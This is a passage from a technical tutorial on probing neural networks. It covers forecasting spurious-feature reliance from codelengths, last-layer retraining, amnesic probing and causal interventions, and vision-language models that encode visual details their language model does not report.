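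The target's own codelength was a much weaker predictor. Its correlation with the number of counterexamples needed ranged from −0.08 to 0.48, depending on the model. This suggests that, on its own, a high probe score for tense would be little help to the company in predicting whether its sorter will use tense. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the target, though. For BERT, the targets' codelengths ranged only from 93 to 443 bits, while those of the spurious features ranged from 12 to 3,421, so most of the variation to be explained came from the spurious features. The 20 datasets also share three grammar rules, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

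### What this codelength measures

Lovering and colleagues describe their method as probing, but they computed the codelengths "without freezing any parameters", so the whole model learned to detect each feature, rather than just a small probe on fixed vectors. The codelength therefore measures how easily fine-tuning can teach the model a feature, and is only weak evidence of how easily a linear probe could read it from the pretrained vectors.

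This makes the forecast better suited to fine-tuning, but also less surprising. For the language datasets, the researchers calculated MDL(t) by training the model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. A model fine-tuned on the task must learn the same distinction from its counterexamples, so a distinction that takes many examples to learn in one setting should also take many in the other. The new finding is that the *ratio* matters, since the spurious feature's codelength comes from a separate measurement.

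Using scores from frozen probes instead could give the wrong answer. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), a linear probe on pretrained BERT detected complete word overlap with only 77% accuracy. This figure isn't comparable with the 90% for semantic roles, because the overlap probe used a single vector for the whole sentence pair, while the semantic-role figure comes from a different kind of probe and task. Someone who compared them anyway would predict that fine-tuned BERT relies on the roles. The company should measure the target feature and the competing features with the same classifier, input and number of examples.

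### Why the easier feature wins

A small example shows how ease and evidence interact. Suppose the encoder is frozen and its vector has two coordinates. One is 3s, where s is 1 if the message contains "refund" and −1 if it doesn't. The other is t, which is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The correct answer always equals t, and s agrees with t except in a fraction p of messages. A linear reader computes

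score = u · 3s + w · t

and starts with u and w at zero.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so u grows three times as fast as w while counterexamples have little effect, and the score is w(9s + t). The reader soon fits most messages, with u at about 0.3 and w at about 0.1. On a message where "refund" is misleading, s and t have opposite signs, so the score is about 0.8 in the wrong direction.

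The only solution without errors is u = 0 and w = 1. The counterexamples push the weights towards it slowly because they are rare. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the reader starts to classify counterexamples correctly after about 1,600 steps if they make up 1% of the messages, and after about 16,000 if they make up 0.1%. If training stops after 1,000 steps, the reader relies on "refund" in both cases. If the two coordinates were equally large, it would classify the counterexamples correctly from the first step. Unlike feature distortion, this failure doesn't require changing the encoder.

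Real encoders give some features much more variance than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, and the output layer computed both linearly from the last hidden layer. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. This gap is about as large as in the example above, where the coordinate for "refund" has nine times the variance of the one for tense.

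The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Teaching them the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute parity in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over more directions. In networks that had learned parity first, the gap disappeared when the researchers counted all activity related to the four bits. In transformers that gave their answers one after another, features reported earlier also took up more of the representation.

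In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues warn that many common methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises vectors by the directions in which they vary most. The first two components of these networks' representations showed the easy feature clearly and the hard one hardly at all. If the company uses this method to shorten its vectors and save storage, it may discard information about tense before any probe is applied.

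Whitening, which rescales a representation so that it varies equally in every direction, could help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) names this remedy for linear probes in its title. In the "refund" example, whitening the training vectors would remove the slow phase of learning if there are some counterexamples. With real data, whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise, so the company would have to test it.

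### Probing before any training

A network's preference for some features over others may be predictable from its random starting weights. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures of objects that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two kinds of untrained image network, linear probes could extract colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. In some layers, the feature they relied on less became harder to extract than it had been before training.

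That matches the order from the untrained networks, but it is only two comparisons, and guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Hermann and Lampinen's other experiment is more informative, because it varied how reliable the easy feature was. The inputs were again strings of bits. A hard feature, which required computing an XOR, matched the label 90% of the time. An easy linear feature matched it between 50% and 100% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it than on the hard feature, although the hard one was more reliable. The training set had 256 examples, which may have been too few to learn the hard feature well, so the preference might weaken with more data.

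Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing untrained networks to predict, with little compute, which features a model will use. The equivalent for a pretrained encoder is to measure how easily features can be extracted after pretraining and before fine-tuning, as Lovering and colleagues did.

### Ignored features are often still there

If the sorter learns to rely on "refund", the company will want to know whether it has to retrain the whole model. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment on bits, probes could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) got more hopeful results in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

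Researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
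|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained without counterexamples failed on most pictures in the worst group. But on pictures without backgrounds, it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned, or kept from its pretraining, the features it needed to recognise them, but its output layer gave too much weight to the background.

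Pretraining can't explain everything, because Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in smaller networks trained from random weights. Each picture had an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear probe trained on balanced data could still classify the bottom image with high accuracy if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse on the much harder photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit disagreed with the label in even 1% of the training pictures, the probe classified all three kinds of bottom image well.

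Kirichenko and colleagues repair the model with deep feature reweighting, which keeps the fine-tuned encoder and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. This new layer is a linear probe that serves as the repaired model's classifier. The accuracy of a linear probe on the fine-tuned encoder, trained and tested on balanced data, therefore directly estimates how well the repaired model will work, although it would have been a poor predictor of the original model's behaviour. They report that on standard benchmarks the repair matches or beats methods that require much more computation.

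*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that last-layer retraining works only if ordinary training has taught the encoder both core and spurious features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The results of Hermann and Lampinen are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues because they come from different conditions. A feature is most likely to be missing if training offered a much easier substitute and few or no counterexamples.

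### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a reward for it instead of being shown a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test in this setting. They added short markers to the start of film reviews and trained GPT-2 to continue the text. The model earned a high reward for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text if the feature was absent.

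| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | the word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | begins with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
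| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Hyphen at the start | even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

The last column shows the share of training prompts that had to be counterexamples for the model to earn a high reward on new counterexamples. The order of the tasks fits the hypothesis exactly. The tasks with the lowest and highest ratios are especially useful to compare because they use the same two features with the roles swapped. GPT-2 needed no counterexamples to rely on the hyphen rather than the number of spaces, but half of the training data had to be counterexamples before it stopped relying on the hyphen.

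Success on counterexamples doesn't show that the model learned the target. Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts that had the target feature without the spurious one, a combination that never occurred in training. More counterexamples clearly improved the reward on these prompts only in the task with ratings. In the task where the target was an even number of spaces, a high rate of counterexamples made the model worse even on prompts with both features. It seems to have learned to write negative text every time. With 50% counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts had the target, so this strategy earned a fairly high reward. In Lovering and colleagues' experiment with numbers, too, the networks eventually recognised the hard targets when a 2 was present but not when it was absent.

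These results come from a small model and artificial markers, and Cruz and colleagues left out training runs that performed badly on prompts with neither feature. Similar results with a larger version of GPT-2, and on a task about toxic text, make it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence. They don't show that it holds for much larger models, or when many spurious features compete at once.

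### After fine-tuning, extractable doesn't mean relied on

The forecasts so far use extractability measured before the model learns the task. Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments show why the finished sorter can score high on a probe for "refund" without relying on the word.

They compared ordinary fine-tuned versions of BERT with versions trained by debiasing methods. These methods use a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. In one of them, each example's loss is multiplied by

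(1 − p_b)^γ

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and γ controls the strength of the correction. If the shortcut already gives the right answer, the example counts for little, so the main model has to learn from the others. The researchers then froze each model and trained a linear probe to detect whether the second sentence repeats a sequence of words from the first. In the table, higher compression (a shorter codelength) means that the shortcut is easier to extract.

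| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Debiased, least accurate version | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased, most accurate version | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The misleading pairs repeat words in this way but are not entailments. The probe could extract the shortcut most easily from the model that was most accurate on these pairs. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also made the shortcut easier to extract. This may be because a model needs to detect word overlap in order to rely on it less.

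Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between robustness and the extractability of the shortcut in six of seven comparisons. Each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the seven correlations (from −0.26 to 0.76) is significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, a similar set of sentence pairs, two debiased models did better on misleading pairs while the shortcut became harder to extract. The experiments provide clear cases in which a model relied on the shortcut less while a probe could extract it more easily, but they don't establish that debiasing always makes a shortcut more extractable.

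Fine-tuning can also make other information harder to extract. Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI reduced the compression for tense from 3.05 to 2.38, and debiasing reversed only a little of that drop. A low tense score on the finished sorter might reflect this kind of loss.

### Gender in a search system

A search system offers another test, because its results can be biased even if its encoder isn't at fault. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied dense retrievers, which convert queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by their dot product with the query. They turned 25 versions of BERT, trained from different random starts, into retrievers, then probed for the gender and occupation of people described in biographies.

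Gender and occupation were both easier to extract from the retrievers than from the original models. Compression rose by 9–47% for gender and by 19–38% for occupation. Gender was still much easier to extract than occupation, but the ratio between them fell. By Lovering and colleagues' reasoning, the retrievers should be less likely than the original models to use gender as a substitute for occupation, though the risk remains.

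Across 24 retrievers, with one outlier excluded, extractability correlated poorly with scores on most of 14 standard search datasets. The researchers then selected questions that specify a gender, such as who was the first *female* holder of an office. Retrievers from which gender was easier to extract did better on those questions, but not on questions about people that didn't specify a gender. An average over a large benchmark can hide the value of a feature that few questions need.

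To test whether gender information caused worse results for questions about women, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed it from the vectors with iterative null-space projection, the linear erasure method described earlier. Performance fell by 5 points on questions that specify a gender and did not change on other questions, so the retrievers had been using gender information to answer the gendered ones. But performance fell equally for questions about women and about men, so the gap remained. They conclude that the bias comes from the queries, the documents or both. For example, articles about women might be less informative.

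After erasure, compression was still 1.4 (1 would mean no gain over sending the labels without a probe), so some gender information may have survived. Even so, if gender information had caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk when most of that information was removed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on classifiers, in which gender extractability did predict biased decisions. A feature's extractability can warn that a model may use it as a shortcut, but a biased result doesn't prove that the model did.

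### Making a forecast

To predict what its sorter will rely on, the company first needs a list of features the sorter might use instead of tense. It can find candidates by training a simple word-count classifier on its messages and seeing which words predict the label. For each serious candidate, it should then measure two codelengths by fine-tuning fresh copies of the encoder, and count the counterexamples in the training data.

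If tense is easier to learn than "refund", the sorter will probably use tense even with few counterexamples. If "refund" is much easier, the sorter will probably rely on that word unless the company adds messages in which it is misleading. These should include both ongoing problems that mention refunds and past problems that don't. With only one kind, the sorter can learn a different wrong rule, as GPT-2 did.

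No known formula converts a ratio into the number of counterexamples needed. T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT on the same datasets, perhaps because the researchers gave it an output layer that wasn't used in its pretraining. The company may also overlook a rival feature, and several weak rivals might together outweigh tense even if none does alone. Lovering and colleagues also caution that their correlations don't prove that making a feature more extractable would cause a model to use it.

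The forecast also takes a lot of computation. Lovering and colleagues calculated each codelength over ten blocks of data, which means fine-tuning the model repeatedly for every feature. If the company can collect a hundred messages in which "refund" is misleading, training the sorter once and testing it on them will usually take less computation. The codelengths are more useful when labelling is the main expense and the company has to decide, before training, which counterexamples to collect.

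## Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read

After training its sorter, the company may want to know whether the sorter uses tense. Probes instead help forecast whether a new reader could use tense, and the two answers can differ.

Suppose the sorter's vector has two coordinates, t and r. t is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, and r is 1 if the message contains "refund" and −1 if it doesn't. The sorter files a message as a past problem whenever r is positive. A probe can read tense perfectly from t, but changing t never changes the folder, so the sorter doesn't use tense. A new classifier on the same vector could still use t. If a test shows that the current sorter doesn't use tense, the company may therefore have to retrain the sorter's last layer, but it has no reason yet to replace the encoder.

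### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders on an entailment task where tense was useless, then probed them for tense. They kept only the MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help separate entailments from other pairs. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally many ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular.

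The table shows probe accuracies for a recurrent encoder that averages its vectors over the words. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
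| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Across all four encoders tested with pretrained word vectors, holding a property constant never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points. The scores fell sharply when training started from random word vectors, so much of the information came from the pretrained ones. Even with random vectors, though, the probes beat guessing, and holding the property constant again made little difference.

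The rule used to select past-tense pairs agreed with the original probing labels on only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in. An artificial task avoids this problem. Each example consisted of two strings of the letters a and b, and the first string "entailed" the second if both began with the same letter. In the noise condition, the researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the c revealed nothing about the answer. A recurrent network learned the task from 20,000 pairs, and a probe could still detect the c from the network's vectors well above chance.

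Shrinking the network's vectors made the c harder to detect but didn't hurt the network's performance on its task. Spare room in the vectors therefore seems to be part of why the network keeps information it doesn't need, since nothing in the training rewards discarding it. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy can't identify the information a model relies on. They add that probing is still informative when someone later uses the vectors for another task, which is the company's situation with a frozen encoder.

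### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what BERT uses by making it "forget" a property:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and continue only if it beats guessing.
2. Remove the property from each word's vector with iterative null-space projection.
3. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much its accuracy falls.
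4. Start again from the original vectors, remove the same number of *random* directions, and measure the fall again. Any edit can do damage, so only a larger fall in step 3 is evidence that the model uses the property.
5. Give the model the true labels of the property as extra input and retrain its output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal took something else as well.

In the main experiment, BERT received the whole sentence and correctly predicted 94% of the words, each from the final vector for that word.

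| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
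| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end much better than guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT at all, while removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on verbs only from 47% to 35%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "a" to "final".

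Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. The rank correlation was close to zero, but with six properties it would have had to reach about 0.9 to be significant. It also depends on how probe accuracy and damage are measured. Measuring each probe's accuracy relative to its baseline of always guessing the most common label raises the correlation with the fall in accuracy to 0.77. Using the raw probe accuracies but subtracting the damage from random removal gives about 0.6. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than this correlation, because they are a clear case of a property that a probe can read and the output layer doesn't need.

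Even that result holds only for the last layer. In the hidden-word version, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy. The layer where a property matters can also differ from the layer where a probe reads it best. With hidden words, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network.

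### Removing too much

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Giving BERT the true grammatical relations afterwards brought its accuracy back to only 74%, which suggests that the removal also took out other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the experiments with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean vector and the mean of all other vectors. LEACE is the one-step erasure described earlier. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

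| Property | Null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With null-space projection, random removal did more damage than the real removal for two of the three properties, so those two runs gave no evidence of use. The other methods passed this check for all three. With them, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 or more under null-space projection, so most of the original damage came from removing more than the property itself. After the researchers added the true labels back, accuracy reached about 97% with either method.

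More precise removal doesn't help if two properties always occur together. Suppose the company tests its sorter on messages in which "refund" appears exactly when the tense is past, so t and r are always equal. The mean vectors for past and present then differ along the direction (1, 1). Removing this direction turns r into (r − t)/2, which is zero for every message, so the sorter, which uses only r, stops working. Removing a random direction would usually do less harm. Giving the sorter the true tense and retraining it would restore its accuracy, because tense predicts "refund" perfectly in these messages. The experiment passes both controls, so the company could wrongly conclude that the sorter was using tense.

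Real probes mix properties in milder ways. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to be as favourable as possible for learning only the intended property. As with a probe that scores well for the wrong reason, the remedy is to test on messages in which the word "refund" does not predict the tense.

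### Removing too little

Linear removal can also leave information that later layers recover. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on the following layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. If the output doesn't change after such an edit, the model may still have rebuilt the property and used it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking the edit itself before looking at the output. Their test case is BERT's choice between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The number of the subject ("boy") should decide the verb, and the number of the nearer noun ("keys") should not. They train separate validation probes for both numbers, on sentences that the edit's own probes never saw and in which the two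 numbers are independent. The validation probes then read the edited vector. Completeness, C, is how closely the reading for the subject matches the intended one. Selectivity, S, is how little the reading for the other noun has changed. (This is a different measure from the selectivity of control tasks.) Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the reliability:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

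An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0.

The validation probes are trained on ordinary vectors and stay fixed when tested on the edited ones. The rest of BERT also stays fixed after the edit, so a fixed probe is a better stand-in for it than a retrained one. A privacy test would need retrained probes, because a contractor can train a new classifier on whatever the company hands over. Canby and colleagues point out that earlier criticism of removal methods had mostly concerned whether someone could fine-tune a model to use the remaining information, not whether the existing model already uses it.

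No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that replace the property's value, turning a singular subject into a plural one, were far more reliable than methods that remove the property. Nonlinear edits worked better in the early and middle layers, and linear edits worked better in the later layers. The more reliable methods also had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. These results come from one model and one simple task, and the validation probes can give wrong results on vectors unlike those they were trained on.

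### States the model never meets

Another objection to these edits is that a vector with tense removed may be unlike anything the sorter received in training, in which case a strange output would show only that the input was strange. The random control partly answers this, because vectors with random directions removed are just as artificial. Replacing past tense with present helps more, since both kinds of vector occur naturally. It also allows a more specific prediction, that messages will move from the "past" folder to the "ongoing" folder and the rest of the sorting will stay the same. General damage can make a sorter worse, but it is unlikely to cause that particular change.

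The best-known example of such a specific change comes from networks that play Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer could read the state of each square from the network's vectors with an error as low as 1.7%.

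To test whether the network used this board, they picked one square and changed its disc from, say, white to black. They did this by adjusting the network's vector x in small steps until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α · (gradient of the probe's loss on the new board)

Here α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because editing a single layer wasn't enough. Later layers also receive information that the edit hasn't changed. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

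They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. With the edit, the network averaged 0.06 errors per board, compared with 2.59 without it. These positions were not in its training data, but it still almost always predicted the legal moves for them. This is good evidence against the worry about unfamiliar states, at least for this network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler edit. Its linear probes had succeeded once the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the vector at every layer flipped a disc as effectively as the gradient method, with 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. The network evidently responds to the directions that the linear probe found.

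In the second half of the game, though, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the full board. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and other methods. An intervention can show that a property affects the output without showing that it is the only one that does.

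In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and had very similar features for it. This broadens the evidence that such models encode the board, but further edits to their representations are needed to test whether each model uses that encoding to choose moves.

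### Where a probe's direction comes from

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which features inside a network produce a linear probe's score. It adapts a tool that replaces the network's feedforward steps with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers normally use this tool to trace which features produced the network's next word.

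In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, much of a toxicity probe's score came from two features in the first layer, one that responds to insults about intelligence and another that responds to expletives and slurs. A truth probe depended partly on a feature that responds to names of cities and countries, which is consistent with a dataset that includes false statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". A probe built on such features might well fail on statements about other subjects, as many truth probes do.

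They then switched off three groups of features: those that influenced only the probe's score, those that influenced only the next word, and those that influenced both.

| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truth score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
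| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and generate the output, but the table supports a weaker claim. They chose the probe-only features because these seemed to influence the probe and not the next word, so their small effect on the next word mainly confirms that the tracing was accurate. The shared features often affected both the probe's score and the next word, and for truth they affected the probe's score far more than the probe-only features did. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the probe-only features didn't change the truth score at all. The experiment also measured effects only on the next word, and a model that represents an insult might use that information later in its reply.

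Failure at a task is even weaker evidence about whether a model uses what a probe can read. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B sequences of nested brackets. Linear probes read the nesting depth from its vectors with 82% accuracy, but the model got 0% of the tasks right. They conclude that the model encodes the depth without using it. But the number of open brackets doesn't determine which kind to close next, so the model could use the depth and still fail. The probes also read vectors from worked solutions that apparently stated the depth, so the model may only have been representing what it had just read. Editing the encoded depth and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

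### When and how to intervene

The company can forecast what a new reader can extract from a frozen encoder without an intervention, but it needs one before claiming that its existing sorter relies on tense, or that changing the tense information would change where messages go. An intervention is also necessary to explain why a vision-language model fails to report a detail that a probe can read from its image vectors.

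1. Collect messages in which tense varies independently of "refund" and other likely substitutes, and write down which outputs should change if the sorter uses tense.
2. Replace past with present, and present with past, instead of removing tense. Keep the edit as small as possible.
3. Check the edited vectors with validation probes trained on separate messages. Tense should have changed, and "refund" should not.
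4. Make edits of the same size in random directions. Since removing twelve random directions hardly affected BERT, this is a low bar. Also edit a property that shouldn't matter, such as the number of the subject.
5. Repeat the test at several layers, and check whether later layers restore the original tense.

| Result | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the predicted outputs, and the control edits don't | The sorter uses tense, at that layer and on messages like these |
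| The control edits change the outputs about as much | Nothing about tense, because the edit may simply have damaged the vectors |
| The outputs don't change, but the validation probes still find the original tense or later layers restore it | Nothing about tense, because the edit failed |
| The outputs don't change, the validation probes find the new tense, and later layers keep it | The sorter makes little use of this form of the tense information at that layer |

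Only the last result is evidence that the sorter ignores tense, and the sorter may still use tense information from another layer or in a nonlinear form. That result also doesn't show whether a new classifier trained on the same representation could use tense. The company can test this by retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their bird classifier.

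## Visual information that vision-language models encode but do not report

Suppose the company's customers start attaching photographs of their routers. A green status light means the fault is over, and a red one means it isn't. The company wants to ask a vision-language model, "What colour is the light on the router?"

Such a model has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the photograph into patches and computes a vector for each one. A connector, often a small neural network, converts these vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then extracts information from the encoder's representation, as converted by the connector, to write the answer.

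Even when a probe can extract the light's colour from the encoder, the prediction that the full model can name it is often wrong, partly because the language model has a harder task than the probe. The company trains the probe to answer one question about one kind of object. The language model has to work out from the question which detail it needs, find that detail among hundreds of patch vectors and turn it into a word, and it may not have been trained on routers.

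### Encoders that beat the models built on them

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this forecast on six tasks that need little knowledge beyond the picture. They used four ready-made vision-language models that differ only in their encoder. Training had changed only each model's connector, so its encoder was identical to the standalone version.

In three of the tasks, one picture has a dot on it and another has four lettered dots, and the model must choose the matching dot. The direct readout compares the encoder's vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and picks the most similar one. This takes no training, so strictly speaking it isn't a probe. To judge which of two objects is closer, the researchers trained a network to predict depth from the encoder's vectors. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

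| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two pictures of the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match a part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
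| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

The readout beat the full model with all four encoders on all six tasks, although one encoder's readout was no better than chance at matching functions. On the matching tasks, the full models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one and chose each answer about as often, which suggests that they were relying on the language model's biases.

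DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the full model built on it wasn't the best on any. However, most of the full models scored so close to chance that their order means little, which weakens the evidence against ranking encoders by readout.

The comparison also favours the readout, which receives the positions of the dots and the right rule for comparing them. The full model has to find the letters in the picture and work out the rule from the question. Its language model also had no training on pictures, but this can't fully explain the drop, because Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

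They then looked for where the information gets lost. The same readouts still worked after the connector and in most layers of the language model, though their performance sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most, and it increased the model's attention to the dots and letters. For these models, it therefore makes sense to train the language model before looking for a better encoder.

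### Positions on a chart

Fu and colleagues' readouts were far from perfect on several tasks, but Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found a case in which the encoder kept all the information the task required. They drew scatter plots on a small grid, gave each point its own combination of shape and colour, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of a particular point, such as the red square. The probes were 100% accurate on the encoders of all three models when tested on pairs of coordinates that were absent from the training data.

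| Model | Probes on the language model's layers | Listing coordinates, best case | Listing coordinates, crowded plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | Accuracy rises but stays below the encoder's | 91% | 20% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Accuracy drops sharply and doesn't recover | 60% | 20% |
| InternVL3 14B | Accuracy stays fairly high | Near perfect | Near perfect |

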